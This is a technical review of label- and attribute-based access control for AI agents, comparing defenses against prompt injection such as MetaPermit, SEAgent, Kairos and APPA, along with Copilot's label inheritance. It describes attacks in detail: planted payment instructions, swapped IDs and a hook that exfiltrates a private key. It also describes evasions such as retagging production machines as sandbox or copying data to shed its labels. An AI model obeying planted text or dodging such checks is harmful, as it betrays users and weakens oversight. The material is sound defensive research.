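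The same method works for cloud tags. The company can create four empty machines, tag one env=sandbox, one env=production and one env=Sandbox, and leave the last without an env tag. It then has the maintenance agent try to delete all four. Under the rule that allows deletion only if env=sandbox, the agent should be able to delete only the first. The test needs a machine that the agent may delete, because otherwise expired credentials could make a faulty rule appear to work by blocking every deletion.

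Build-7 would remain at risk even if the agent passed this test, because the platform would be applying the rule correctly to a wrong tag. Before deleting a machine, the software around the agent could check for recent customer traffic and, if it finds any, ask a person whether to proceed. It could also stop the machine for a week before deleting it, so anyone who still depends on it has time to object.

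## Can a language model be trusted to assign the attributes?

A person could check the 12 sandbox machines by hand, but not every attribute an agent's access might depend on. The AWS MCP Server alone offers more than 15,000 operations, so describing each with five attributes would take more than 75,000 entries. Companies also have archives of unlabeled files, and users phrase their requests in ways nobody can list in advance. Language models can read all of this, so developers have begun using them to fill in attributes for tools, data and individual requests.

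Models can also write the access rules. More and Sural found that this worked for small systems, but as the number of subjects and objects grew, the rules became less accurate and the policies much longer than necessary. In MetaPermit and SEAgent, two research systems from 2026, people write the rules and the model only assigns the attributes.

### Five attributes and a fixed policy

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, describe a system that checks every tool call before an agent carries it out. Its purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For each call, a language model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments of the call and the results of earlier calls. It then fills in five attributes, choosing from fixed values:

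| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false |
| Is the request clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Aligned, misaligned |

Ordinary software then goes through these rules in order and applies the first one that matches:

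1. Refuse if the user does not want an action.
2. Refuse if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Refuse if the tool is misaligned.
4. Refuse if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Refuse if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Refuse if the risk is high and the tool is only supporting.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
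9. Refuse everything else.

There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of values, and the rules allow only eight of them. A reviewer can therefore check the whole policy before anyone uses it. The first eight rules cover all 96 combinations, so the default refusal applies only when the model returns a value that is not on the list. If the model's answer is unreadable, the software substitutes values that the policy refuses.

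### The refund example

In the researchers' example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob a $1,500 overpayment. The agent looks through her transactions and finds one from an attacker named Eve. In the transaction's note, Eve poses as Alice and tells the agent to send $1,500 to Eve. The agent could be fooled into proposing that transfer.

The model should find that Alice wants an action, that her request is clear, that the risk is high and that the money-transfer tool directly serves her goal. But nothing in her request justifies sending money to Eve, so the arguments are misaligned and rule 4 blocks the call. The software returns the reason to the agent, which can try again with Bob's account. The first four values stay the same, but the arguments are now aligned, so rule 8 allows the transfer.

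A rule that allowed or blocked the transfer tool as a whole would treat the two payments the same way. Listing approved recipients could separate them, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

Explaining a refusal also helps the agent complete tasks. In 70 test cases chosen because they involved refusals, the agent completed 60% of the users' tasks when it received the full explanation and 50% when the software blocked calls silently.

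### How well did MetaPermit work?

Ma and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of simulated tasks. Four, including banking and office work, come from the AgentDojo benchmark. The other three, on shopping, daily life and the code-hosting site GitHub, come from AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended. They tested each of 1,509 pairs of user task and attacker's goal with five styles of planted instruction, for a total of 7,545 attack cases.

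The researchers ran every case with two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3-235B, each time using the same model for the agent and for filling in the attributes. They compared MetaPermit with an unprotected agent and two other defenses, CaMeL and IPIGuard. CaMeL separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, and IPIGuard fixes a plan of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content.

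| Defense | Attacks that succeeded, MiniMax | Tasks completed, MiniMax | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen | Tasks completed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 62.8% | 26.49% | 62.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.8% | 0.46% | 42.2% |
| IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.3% | 3.14% | 42.0% |
| MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.9% | 0.00% | 50.1% |

The 0.08% for MetaPermit represents six cases. The researchers examined them and found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, where the model rejected it, and that the agent had not carried out any of the attacks.

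The paper's headline improvement of "up to 109%" in task completion is relative to CaMeL on MiniMax, where MetaPermit completed about twice as many tasks. CaMeL often stopped after retrieving information, without finishing the task. Stopping early also kept it safe from attack. On both models, agents completed fewer tasks with MetaPermit than with no defense.

Most of that loss came from the open-ended tasks. With MiniMax, completion in the four AgentDojo sets fell from 72.0% to 69.4%. With Qwen, completion fell from 69% to 19% on GitHub tasks and from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks. AgentDyn includes third-party instructions that the agent sometimes needs to follow, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that requires the user's request to justify every argument. MetaPermit did worst on these open-ended tasks, which are also where it would be most useful, because nobody can write the rules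 for them in advance.

The protection also depends on the model. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 9.01% to 1.50%, or from roughly 680 successful attacks to 113. In the banking tasks, 5.83% of attacks still succeeded.

MetaPermit was somewhat more consistent than a model that simply answered "permit" or "deny", but it still gave both answers to more than half of the test queries. The researchers submitted the same 50 queries to each system 20 times. MetaPermit made the same decision in all 20 runs for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the direct judge. The paper describes this as 31% more consistent, a difference of five queries. All five attributes stayed the same for only three of the 50 queries. For another 18, the values changed but the policy happened to give the same decision each time.

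### What can planted text change?

Two of the five attributes, whether the user wants an action and whether the request is clear, are defined to depend only on the user's request. Ma and colleagues conclude that content the agent retrieves cannot influence these two. However, the model assigns all five at once, from a prompt that also contains the results of earlier tool calls. The model can still read those results when it assigns the two attributes, even though the definitions specify what it should consider.

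One of the paper's experiments partly supports this. The researchers gave the model 95 malicious calls with planted text that revealed the policy and told the model which values to choose. The planted text changed "wants an action" to the value the attacker needed in about two calls, and "clear" in about one. Random variation could explain changes this rare, since the values also vary between identical runs. MetaPermit's design allows a company to remove the doubt by having the model fill in these two attributes in a separate step that shows it only the user's request.

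The other three attributes depend on the proposed call, which planted text may already have influenced. In the same experiment, the planted text lowered the risk rating in 16.8% of the 95 calls. The policy still refused every call, because the model rated the arguments as misaligned each time.

That is a good result, but the test hardly covers the refund example. The model's answer about the tool would have blocked 94 of the 95 calls by itself, so only one call depended on the arguments alone. In the refund example, the attacker wants the same tool Alice needs, and four of the five attributes already have the values rule 8 requires, so the attacker would need to change only one.

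That one value is hardest to judge when the user tells the agent to take an argument from something it reads. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates an attack on CaMeL that exploits this. A homeowner asks the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds a different ID to the message, and the agent lets the attacker in. The researchers did not try this on MetaPermit, but a model that saw only the request and the altered message would have little basis for telling which ID was right.

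MetaPermit also assumes that tool descriptions are true. This is reasonable if a company writes its own tools, but the operator of an outside MCP server writes the descriptions of the tools it offers. If a tool is described as saving a draft email but sends it instead, the model may rate the call as low-risk, and rule 7 will allow it. A description could also contain planted instructions. MetaPermit's prompt includes a warning not to trust tool results, but no such warning about descriptions.

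### Labeling tools before the agent runs

SEAgent, the system proposed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, assigns its attributes in advance instead of for each call. Text that an agent reads while working therefore cannot change them. The attributes describe three kinds of thing:

| Subject | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external, physical |
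| Tool | Type of action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy of its contents or output | General, personal |
| Tool, agent or database | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

SEAgent records how information moves between users, agents, tools and the databases that agents search for background information, and compares these paths with its rules. One rule blocks a call if information from an unfiltered external tool leads to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity. Another prevents an untrusted agent from using any tool above low sensitivity, even through a trusted agent. In the paper's example, a malicious web search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the request because it began with the untrusted agent.

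SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so it fails open when a label makes a tool look safer than it is. The deny rule for env=production fails open in the same way when a production machine lacks the tag.

The researchers used OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, to label the tools, and then had people check and correct the labels. To measure the model's accuracy, they had it and human annotators label 80 tools separately. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for the sensitivity labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

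In the published labels, the model and the people disagreed on 19 of 400 values, or just under 5%. Most of the differences were harmless or made the model's label more cautious than the people's. Of the six disagreements about sensitivity, the model assigned the higher level in five.

The sixth was a tool that opens web pages. People labeled it a moderate-sensitivity execute action because it could take a user to a phishing site, but the model labeled it a low-sensitivity read action. With the model's label, the rule against unfiltered information would not stop planted text from sending the agent to a phishing site. The model also labeled the output of a tool for updating Facebook profiles as general, but people considered it personal.

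Human labels can be wrong too. People rated a tool that reads shared calendars as low sensitivity, even though they labeled its output as personal. The model rated the tool as high sensitivity, which fits the written criteria better.

With the corrected labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.82% against a rival defense called IsolateGPT. When attackers planted instructions in a database instead, IsolateGPT failed in 43% to 55% of cases if its central planning component read the database, while SEAgent still failed in none. The researchers state that these results assume proper labels. They did not measure how many attacks would succeed with the model's uncorrected labels, so the results don't show how well SEAgent would protect a company that skipped the human check.

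SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks in a third benchmark. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which had the label "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted. That would unblock both tasks, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so text planted there could also reach the same tools. Companies will often be tempted to relabel a source as trusted when its label blocks useful work.

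Like MetaPermit, SEAgent assumes that its tools come from a trusted source. A false tool description could mislead both the model and the person who checks its work, since both read it. The resulting label would apply to every later call.

### How often do models miss sensitive data?

Sensitivity labels on files and databases pose the same problem on a larger scale. The most important measure is recall, the share of sensitive items that the model finds, because a rule that blocks only labeled data does not block the items the model misses.

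In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) report that their method, which uses language models, found 94% of sensitive database columns, compared with 63% for commercial tools. The method first identifies the type of data in a column and then considers the rest of the table. An address, for example, is likely to need protection if it belongs to a private person but not if it belongs to a public office. Sometimes the table is not enough to judge whether data is sensitive. A hospital's coordinates may be harmless in one country but dangerous to publish in a war zone, so for such data the model also looks up local rules.

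Other results vary more. In *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four datasets. Its macro F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged columns that are personal, ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. It overlooked a column of email addresses with the meaningless name "kzwwskxzgjgc" and a column of Croatian national identity numbers. The researchers judged its miss rate on realistic data still too high for practical use. CASSED, a specialized model, scored 0.996 on the dataset it was trained on and only 0.35 on another. Newer language models may do better than GPT-4o, but a company should test them on its own data.

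Column names can lead a classifier to miss sensitive data or to flag data that isn't sensitive. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) gives the examples of a column called `customer_ref` that is full of working card numbers and one called `credit_card_note` that contains only free text. In the paper's test on columns built so that their names contradicted their contents, a classifier that relied on names got every column wrong. Reading the values avoids this problem but exposes the sensitive data to the model.

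Even very high recall may not be enough when a task involves many fields. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested a classifier for a system that replaces sensitive values with reference numbers before an agent sees them. The classifier found 99.22% of the 44,799 protected fields, but it missed at least one field in 117 of the 996 tasks, or about 12%.

If a classifier misses each field independently with probability m, the chance that it finds all n fields in a task is

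(1 − m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.78% and an average of 45 fields per task, about 70% of tasks would have no missed fields if misses were independent. The actual figure was 88%, probably because the misses were concentrated in fewer tasks. A company that wants to know how many tasks are safe should not rely on the recall for individual fields.

Ma and Schmid also removed protection from fields at random to see how many of 496 attacks would then expose a protected value:

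| Protected fields missed | Attacks that exposed a protected value |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 17.1% |

Marking too many fields as sensitive did far less harm than marking too few. When up to 20% of the harmless fields were wrongly protected and no sensitive ones were missed, no attack exposed a protected value, and the agent still completed about 82% of its tasks. This is a good reason to configure a classifier to mark doubtful cases as sensitive, at least where the agent can work with a reference number in place of the real value. The case is weaker when a label blocks a file completely, because people will look for ways around a system that keeps refusing harmless files.

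Published error rates can also be easy to misread. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people checked 361 posts in which a model had found no personal disclosures about AI agents' owners, and found that six did contain some. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 1.7%, but it is the share of cleared posts that contained disclosures, not the share of posts with disclosures that the model missed. If a model cleared 98,000 of a company's 100,000 files with the same error rate, about 1,600 of the cleared files would be sensitive. Even if all 2,000 files it flagged were sensitive, the model would have missed about 45% of the company's sensitive files.

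### Is a wrong attribute better than a wrong verdict?

Ma and colleagues argue that attributes with fixed values are harder to manipulate than a direct verdict on whether to allow a call. An attacker needs only one word from a model that gives the verdict directly, but needs a combination of values that the policy allows when the system is MetaPermit. The attacker cannot change the policy. If something goes wrong, a log of the values can show which one caused the problem.

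The comparison between MetaPermit and the direct judge used samples of the same cases. On Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit completed 29% of the tasks and the direct judge 13%. On both models, fewer attacks succeeded against MetaPermit, but the difference was less than half a percentage point.

The paper says that the two approaches differed only in the form of the answer, but the prompts it reproduces differ in other ways. MetaPermit's prompt warns that tool results may contain planted instructions and tells the model to ignore any that ask it to send money or reveal secrets. The direct judge's prompt has no such warning. Some of MetaPermit's advantage may therefore come from better instructions, and a fair test would give both models the same ones.

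A wrong attribute can also make a bad decision look well justified. If the model wrongly marks the transfer to Eve as aligned, the record will contain a clear request, a suitable tool, justified arguments and a correct application of rule 8. A reviewer who checks whether the software followed the policy will find nothing wrong. If the model had only answered "permit", it would at least be obvious that the decision rested on a model's judgment. The researchers acknowledge that their policy cannot verify the attributes it receives.

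The bounded attributes seem better on balance than a direct verdict, mainly because people can check them. A reviewer can sample calls, judge whether the request justified the arguments, and calculate an error rate for that attribute. Being able to check the values helps only if someone compares them with the original request instead of treating them as facts.

SEAgent's labels are easier to check in this way, because each tool has only one set and a correction applies to every later call. But the labels are the same for a payment to Bob as for one to Eve. A company could use fixed labels to describe what a tool can do and a model to judge whether a particular call makes sense.

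The safest arrangement is to let the attributes a model assigns remove access but never grant it. The maintenance agent would still need the platform's permission to delete a machine, and the model could only add a refusal. Even if the model made a mistake or planted text misled it, the agent could do no more than its permissions already allowed. When the company calculates the agent's effective reach, it should therefore ignore the model's checks, just as it ignores marks on agents' requests.

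Such a check would probably not save build-7. If someone asked the agent to delete unused sandbox machines, a model that saw env=sandbox in the tool results would have good reason to consider the deletion justified.

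## What label should the things an agent writes carry?

An agent can remove a restriction without editing any label by copying protected contents into a new file. Suppose the maintenance agent reads an incident report labeled Confidential and writes a summary. If the summary starts without a label, a rule that blocks Confidential files does not apply to it. The original still has its label and the rule hasn't changed, so a log of label changes would show nothing unusual.

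Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns that agents can become a path for "sensitivity downgrade" in this way, whether the user is careless or malicious. Information about whether a text can be trusted can be lost in the same way. If an agent copies a line from a customer's support ticket into a runbook that other agents follow, the customer's text looks like a company instruction.

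### Merging labels

A label that covers both problems has two parts. Confidentiality states how widely people may share the contents, and integrity states how far anyone may rely on them. A company might use the levels public < internal < confidential for the first and untrusted < trusted for the second. When an agent combines inputs with the labels (c₁, i₁), …, (cₙ, iₙ), its output gets the label

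(max(c₁, …, cₙ), min(i₁, …, iₙ)).

Confidentiality takes the strictest value and integrity the lowest. For example, the maintenance agent might read three documents and write a report on build-7:

| Document | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The company's deletion runbook | Internal | Trusted |
| A list of customers who use build-7 | Confidential | Trusted |
| A support ticket from an outside sender | Public | Untrusted |
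| The agent's report | Confidential | Untrusted |

None of the inputs has this combination. The report can't go on the public status page because the agent read the customer list. The agent also read the ticket, so another agent should not delete a machine just because the report names it. The report gets this label even if the agent used nothing from the ticket, since nobody can reliably trace which inputs shaped a model's output.

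Two confidentiality labels can differ without either being stricter. For example, if Ana and Ben may read a personnel file while Ben and Cara may read a legal file, neither file has the stricter label. A summary of both files should be open only to Ben, the one person who may read both. Labels that can always be merged this way form a lattice. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, traces the theory behind these systems to Denning's axioms for the flow of information.

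### Three rules from early computer security

Researchers working for the US military faced the same problem in the 1970s. The best-known model from that time, by Bell and LaPadula, does not let a program read from one level while writing to a lower one. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains that the program might put secret information into the lower object. The object's contents would then no longer match its recorded level, and the system could not control what happened next. In this report's terms, the program would have caused tag drift.

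Bell's rule compares the objects a program has open at the same time. That is too narrow for an agent, because a file's text stays in the language model's context after the agent closes the file. A rule for agents has to count everything the agent has read, or treat the context as an open object.

Another principle associated with the model, tranquility, forbids changing an object's label while the object is in use. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) shows what can happen without it, using an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever a program asks for access to something, System Z lowers every program and object to the lowest level and then grants the request. No program has access above its level, so System Z meets the model's definition of a secure system, yet every program can get access to everything. McLean concludes that a definition of security has to restrict the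 changes a system can make as well as the states it can be in. An agent exploits the same weakness if it tags each production machine env=sandbox before deleting it.

McLean also notes that a later account of the model omits tranquility and includes a rule that violates it. McLean finds this understandable, because a system that never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive to use. Tranquility doesn't help with the agent's summary, because a new file has no earlier label to keep.

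Biba's low-water-mark rule comes closer. It concerns integrity and lets a program's own level fall as the program reads. If i(s) is the level of program s and i(o) the level of object o, then after s reads o,

i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).

The program may write only to objects at or below its own integrity level. If the trusted maintenance agent reads the support ticket, it becomes untrusted and can no longer edit the runbook. The ticket's text can never reach an object with higher integrity than the ticket, however many programs pass it along, because each reader ends up at or below the level of what it read.

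A variant of the rule allows the write and lowers the object's label instead. The lower label shows that the runbook may now contain bad edits, though it doesn't prevent them. By the same reasoning, new files could start at the level the agent has reached when it writes them.

### Kairos follows values across the agent's boundary

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents whose inner workings are hidden. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it checks every file operation and network request that crosses the boundary. The company's policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive locations and the data that each outside party may receive. Kairos treats all other content as untrusted and public.

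The monitor keeps a set T of values that the agent has received from trusted sources. The set can start with values from the user's request, such as an email address. When a trusted source delivers a value v at step n,

Tₙ = Tₙ₋₁ ∪ {v}.

Only incoming data can add to T, so the agent cannot make an attacker's address trusted by repeating that address in what it sends or writes.

The agent might still try to get the address into T by writing it to a file in a trusted folder and reading it back. Kairos therefore has a second rule, under which any location the agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent has already read. After the agent reads an untrusted web page, any file it writes is labeled untrusted, and a later session that opens the file gets untrusted data.

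The monitor then handles each action in one of three ways:

1. It refuses the action if the company's policy forbids it outright.
2. It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from T and the recipient may receive the data.
3. Otherwise, it holds the action, and a second language model or a person decides.

While the monitor holds an action, the agent can often continue on a temporary copy of its files. In the paper's example, an agent follows a planted guide and installs a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. The hook might be harmless, so the monitor holds it. When the agent next saves a version, the hook tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks this, and the attempt gives the second model good reason to discard the hook.

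The monitor treats a value as trusted only if it matches one in T exactly, apart from capitalization and spaces. It applies a looser test for sensitive data, treating an action as carrying such data if any word or similar fragment from a sensitive source appears in it. If the monitor fails to recognize a trusted value, it holds a harmless action, but if it fails to recognize sensitive data, the data leaks.

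Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, on AgentDyn, and on AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defense:

| Benchmark and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, unprotected | Tasks completed without an attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
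| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

In the AgentDojo test, CaMeL stopped even more attacks, letting through only 0.2%, but completed just 38.0% of the tasks.

The three models in the table are old, and newer ones are less vulnerable to these attacks. With Qwen3.6-35B, a more recent open-weight model, 28.3% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without protection and 1.3% with Kairos. The tests also measured only successful attacks and completed tasks, so they didn't check whether the files an agent wrote had the right labels. None of the benchmarks includes an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate, such as copying data from file to file until its label is gone. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the rule for written files works.

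That rule can fail because Kairos attaches sensitivity to a location. If the agent moves a sensitive file without reading it first, the file loses its label. Azure rules based on file paths fail in the same way when a caller can rename files. Kairos can also miss data that the agent disguises, for instance by encoding it.

### APPA lets the label only tighten

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, track labels in the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The agent has one running label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read what it knows and t is its level of trust. A tool result with the label (R′, t′) changes this to

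(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

The label can only stay the same or tighten, and it can tighten only a limited number of times. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is 11.

Before allowing a call, APPA calculates what the agent's label would be afterward. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step. In one test scenario, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. If the software checked only the agent's current label, it would allow the call, and the problem would be detected only after the email had gone out. APPA includes the ledger's label in the check and blocks the call before the tool reads anything. For calls it allows, APPA also checks the actual result before the agent sees it, in case the tool returns something not covered by its description.

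Many tools have no labels. When an agent uses one, APPA gives the agent a partial label, which combines what is known so far with a list of sources whose labels are unknown. Treating the tool's results as public would be risky, and treating them as secret would block a lot of harmless work. With a partial label, a maintenance agent that uses an unlabeled inventory tool can keep working with the result. If the agent tries to email that result to a supplier, APPA must check who may read it, so it calls a function that the company has registered to assign the missing label. The company limits how permissive that label may be. If no suitable function exists, APPA blocks the email.

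This fails closed only when the answer matters, so a company can label its tools gradually. The paper's proof that partial labels are as safe as complete ones assumes that the function never assigns a label that is too weak. That assumption is doubtful if the function is a language model, because language models often misjudge sensitivity.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios. They compared it with two configurations of FIDES, a system for tracking labels that is available in Microsoft's Agent Framework. The ranges cover all three models and two styles of prompt, one of which encouraged the agents to follow planted instructions:

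| Benchmark | Tasks completed, APPA | Attacks that succeeded, APPA | Tasks completed, FIDES | Attacks that succeeded, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0 of 720 | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0 of 600 | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The comparison on Bench-Corp isn't quite fair to FIDES, because the policies the researchers wrote for FIDES left out several things the scenarios test, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. The 1,320 runs without a successful attack are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they repeat the same 44 tasks.

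APPA did worst on tasks where an agent uses stored notes that an attacker may have altered. With ordinary prompts, it completed 71 of 150 runs of these tasks, while the simpler FIDES configuration completed all 150. But the FIDES configuration did not check what passed from the notes to the user, and with the other style of prompt, 103 of 150 attacks on the notes succeeded.

The researchers left out AgentDojo partly because the strongest current models already resist its standard attacks without a defense. This is another reason not to expect Kairos to make as much difference to these models as it did to GPT-4.1.

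### What Microsoft 365 Copilot does

Copilot applies the confidentiality half of the merge rule. Microsoft says that when Copilot creates content from several labeled files, the result takes the highest-priority label. Kusenberg points out that Copilot already did this for some Word drafts in 2024, before the July 2026 change extended it to other generated files.

Kusenberg tried this with a conversation about a fictitious acquisition, Project Atlas. Copilot turned the conversation into a Word report, which carried the label Highly Confidential although Kusenberg had not chosen one. Copilot also wrote that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg does not count that as evidence, because a model wrote it. The label shown in Word is better evidence, since it belongs to the file and other security software can read it.

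Inherited labels can only raise the protection of an existing document. According to Microsoft, an inherited label replaces a lower-priority label, even one a person chose, but never a higher-priority one.

The rule depends on Copilot finding a label on the source, which it often cannot do:

| Source | Why the label is lost |
|---|---|
| Messages in a Teams channel whose team is labeled Confidential | The messages do not inherit the team's label |
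| Meeting chats with their own label | Copilot does not recognize these labels |
| The date, time and recipients of a labeled meeting invitation | The label covers only the body of the invitation |
| Labeled Power BI data that reaches Copilot Chat through a connector | Copilot Chat does not recognize labels on external data |

Inheritance also doesn't work if the source file has no label, or if Copilot fails to read the label, as happened with some emails in early 2026.

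Choosing the highest label can also expose information that merging the labels would protect. Suppose a personnel file is encrypted for the HR department and a legal file for the lawyers, and the legal label has the higher priority. A summary of both gets the legal label and its protection, so the lawyers can read details from a personnel file they could not open. A true merge would limit the summary to people who may read both files.

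Even a true merge of labels can be too weak, because harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. A list of office addresses and a list of planned visits may both be labeled internal, but together they could reveal where the chief executive will be on Tuesday. For such cases, *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a newsletter article on label inheritance, recommends labeling the finished document automatically based on its contents. This can catch combinations with a recognizable form, but it would probably miss one like the addresses and visits.

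If a user adds Copilot's text to an existing document that cannot take the inherited label, Copilot fails closed and does not insert the text. If Copilot cannot apply the label to a newly generated file, Kusenberg reports, the user gets a notification and is supposed to sort out the label before sharing the file. Correct labeling then depends on the user reading the notification and acting on it.

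Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so its answer can reveal a file's contents to people who aren't allowed to open it. A company also cannot stop users from copying the answer elsewhere. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* recommends testing how labels behave in each app that employees rely on, which seems wise given how many exceptions there are.

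Sensitivity labels also don't indicate integrity. If Copilot combines a plan labeled Highly Confidential with a web page that an attacker wrote, the result gets the same label, and a reader may trust it more for that reason.

### What if labels become too strict to work with?

The main objection to merging is that labels only get stricter, so an agent eventually can't do anything useful. Biba's rule already had this problem, since a program could lock itself out of files it needed and had to restart to regain access. Hempel and colleagues expect that Kairos would hold nearly all actions after the first untrusted page if every action inherited the labels of everything the agent had read.

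Both papers measured how much strict labels reduce the work an agent completes. When Kairos refused every action it would otherwise have held, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. On Bench-Corp, one model completed 88% of tasks with the full version of APPA. It completed 56.5% when the researchers removed APPA's separate branches for risky reading, and 35.0% when they removed its suggestions for getting past a refusal. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. Strict labels were enough to stop the attacks in these tests, but they reduced the number of tasks completed by between a third and three-fifths.

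APPA's branches keep the main agent's label from tightening. If a support agent has to read a public web page, it starts a temporary copy of itself to read it. The copy may return only values in a preset format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and no free text. APPA then discards the copy's context, so the main agent never sees the page.

A fixed form limits what an attacker can send, but a planted instruction could still get the copy to report a trivial ticket as critical, so the company has to decide whether to trust such values. The values can also leak secrets. A severity level with four options carries two bits of information and a ticket number below one million carries about 20, so a copy that runs many times could reveal a password piece by piece. Discarding the copy does not undo what it did outside. Any file it wrote remains and should have the copy's label, not the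 cleaner label of the main agent.

Some work requires lowering a label, such as sending a customer a summary of a confidential incident. Bell's model exempts trusted programs from the rule against writing to a lower level, but only if someone has shown that they will not mix information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for a language model that reads untrusted text.

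APPA uses narrower exceptions. An authorized person or program can approve one exact call, but the approval doesn't change the agent's label or cover the next call. A company can also register a program that removes certain data, such as customer names, and produces a copy with a weaker label. The company sets limits on both in advance, and the agent cannot change them.

An approval can still release data it shouldn't if an attacker has influenced what is being approved. Zdancewic and Myers (2001) called the missing condition robust declassification, meaning that an attacker who can interfere with a system should learn no more from its releases than one who can only watch. Suppose a manager agrees to send the customer "the incident summary," and a planted instruction then gets the agent to add the customer list. The manager was entitled to approve a summary, but the attacker chose what it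 contained. APPA's approvals apply only to the exact call, so the altered email would need a new approval. They do not help if the list was already in the email and the manager failed to notice it.

Kairos does not fully meet this condition, because it uses a second model to decide on held actions, and that model reads untrusted text when deciding. The AutoDojo attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The second model mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's. A company can limit the damage by setting rules that forbid some actions outright, because the second model cannot override them. The researchers used no such rules in their tests, to avoid blocking known attacks in advance.

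Needing approvals also lowers the completion rate of long tasks. When Kairos releases an action, the data keeps its label, so the next action that uses the same data may be held again. In AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action were completed at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more at 62%. Hempel and colleagues suggest that a single approval could cover all later uses of the same data for the same recipient, but each approval would then release more than anyone had reviewed.

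For the report on build-7, the company could let the agent raise the label but not lower it. If a colleague needs a version without customer names, a fixed program can remove them and a person can check the exact text before giving it a lower label. Removing the names makes the report less confidential but no more trustworthy, so before another agent acts on the list of machines to delete, the list needs a separate check against a source the first agent cannot write to.

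## How can it be shown afterwards why access was allowed?

If the maintenance agent deletes build-7 and customers lose their service, the company will want to know why the platform allowed it. An ordinary log entry shows that the agent's role deleted the machine at a certain time. It usually doesn't show which rule permitted the deletion or which value of `env` the platform checked, and the tag may have disappeared with the machine.

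A decision record is a log entry that fills this gap. Someone else can check it only if it contains enough to work out the decision again:

| What the record holds | Example |
|---|---|
| Caller | The maintenance agent's role, and the session it used |
| Action | Terminate |
| Resource | The permanent identifier of build-7 |
| Policy version | Version 14 of the agent's policy |
| Every attribute value the rule used | env=sandbox |
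| Who last wrote each value, and when | The maintenance agent, at 10:00 |
| Result and time | Allowed, at 10:02 |

Let q be the request (the caller, action and resource), A the attribute values, and P_v version v of the policy. The result d should then be

d = P_v(q, A).

A reviewer who has all of these can repeat the calculation. If the result differs from d, the platform misapplied its own rule, as Copilot did with labeled emails. If it matches, the platform applied the rule as written, and any fault lies in the policy or the attributes. The reviewer then needs to know who wrote the attributes and when. Otherwise, a false env=sandbox tag that the agent attached two minutes earlier looks the same as a correct one that an administrator attached last year.

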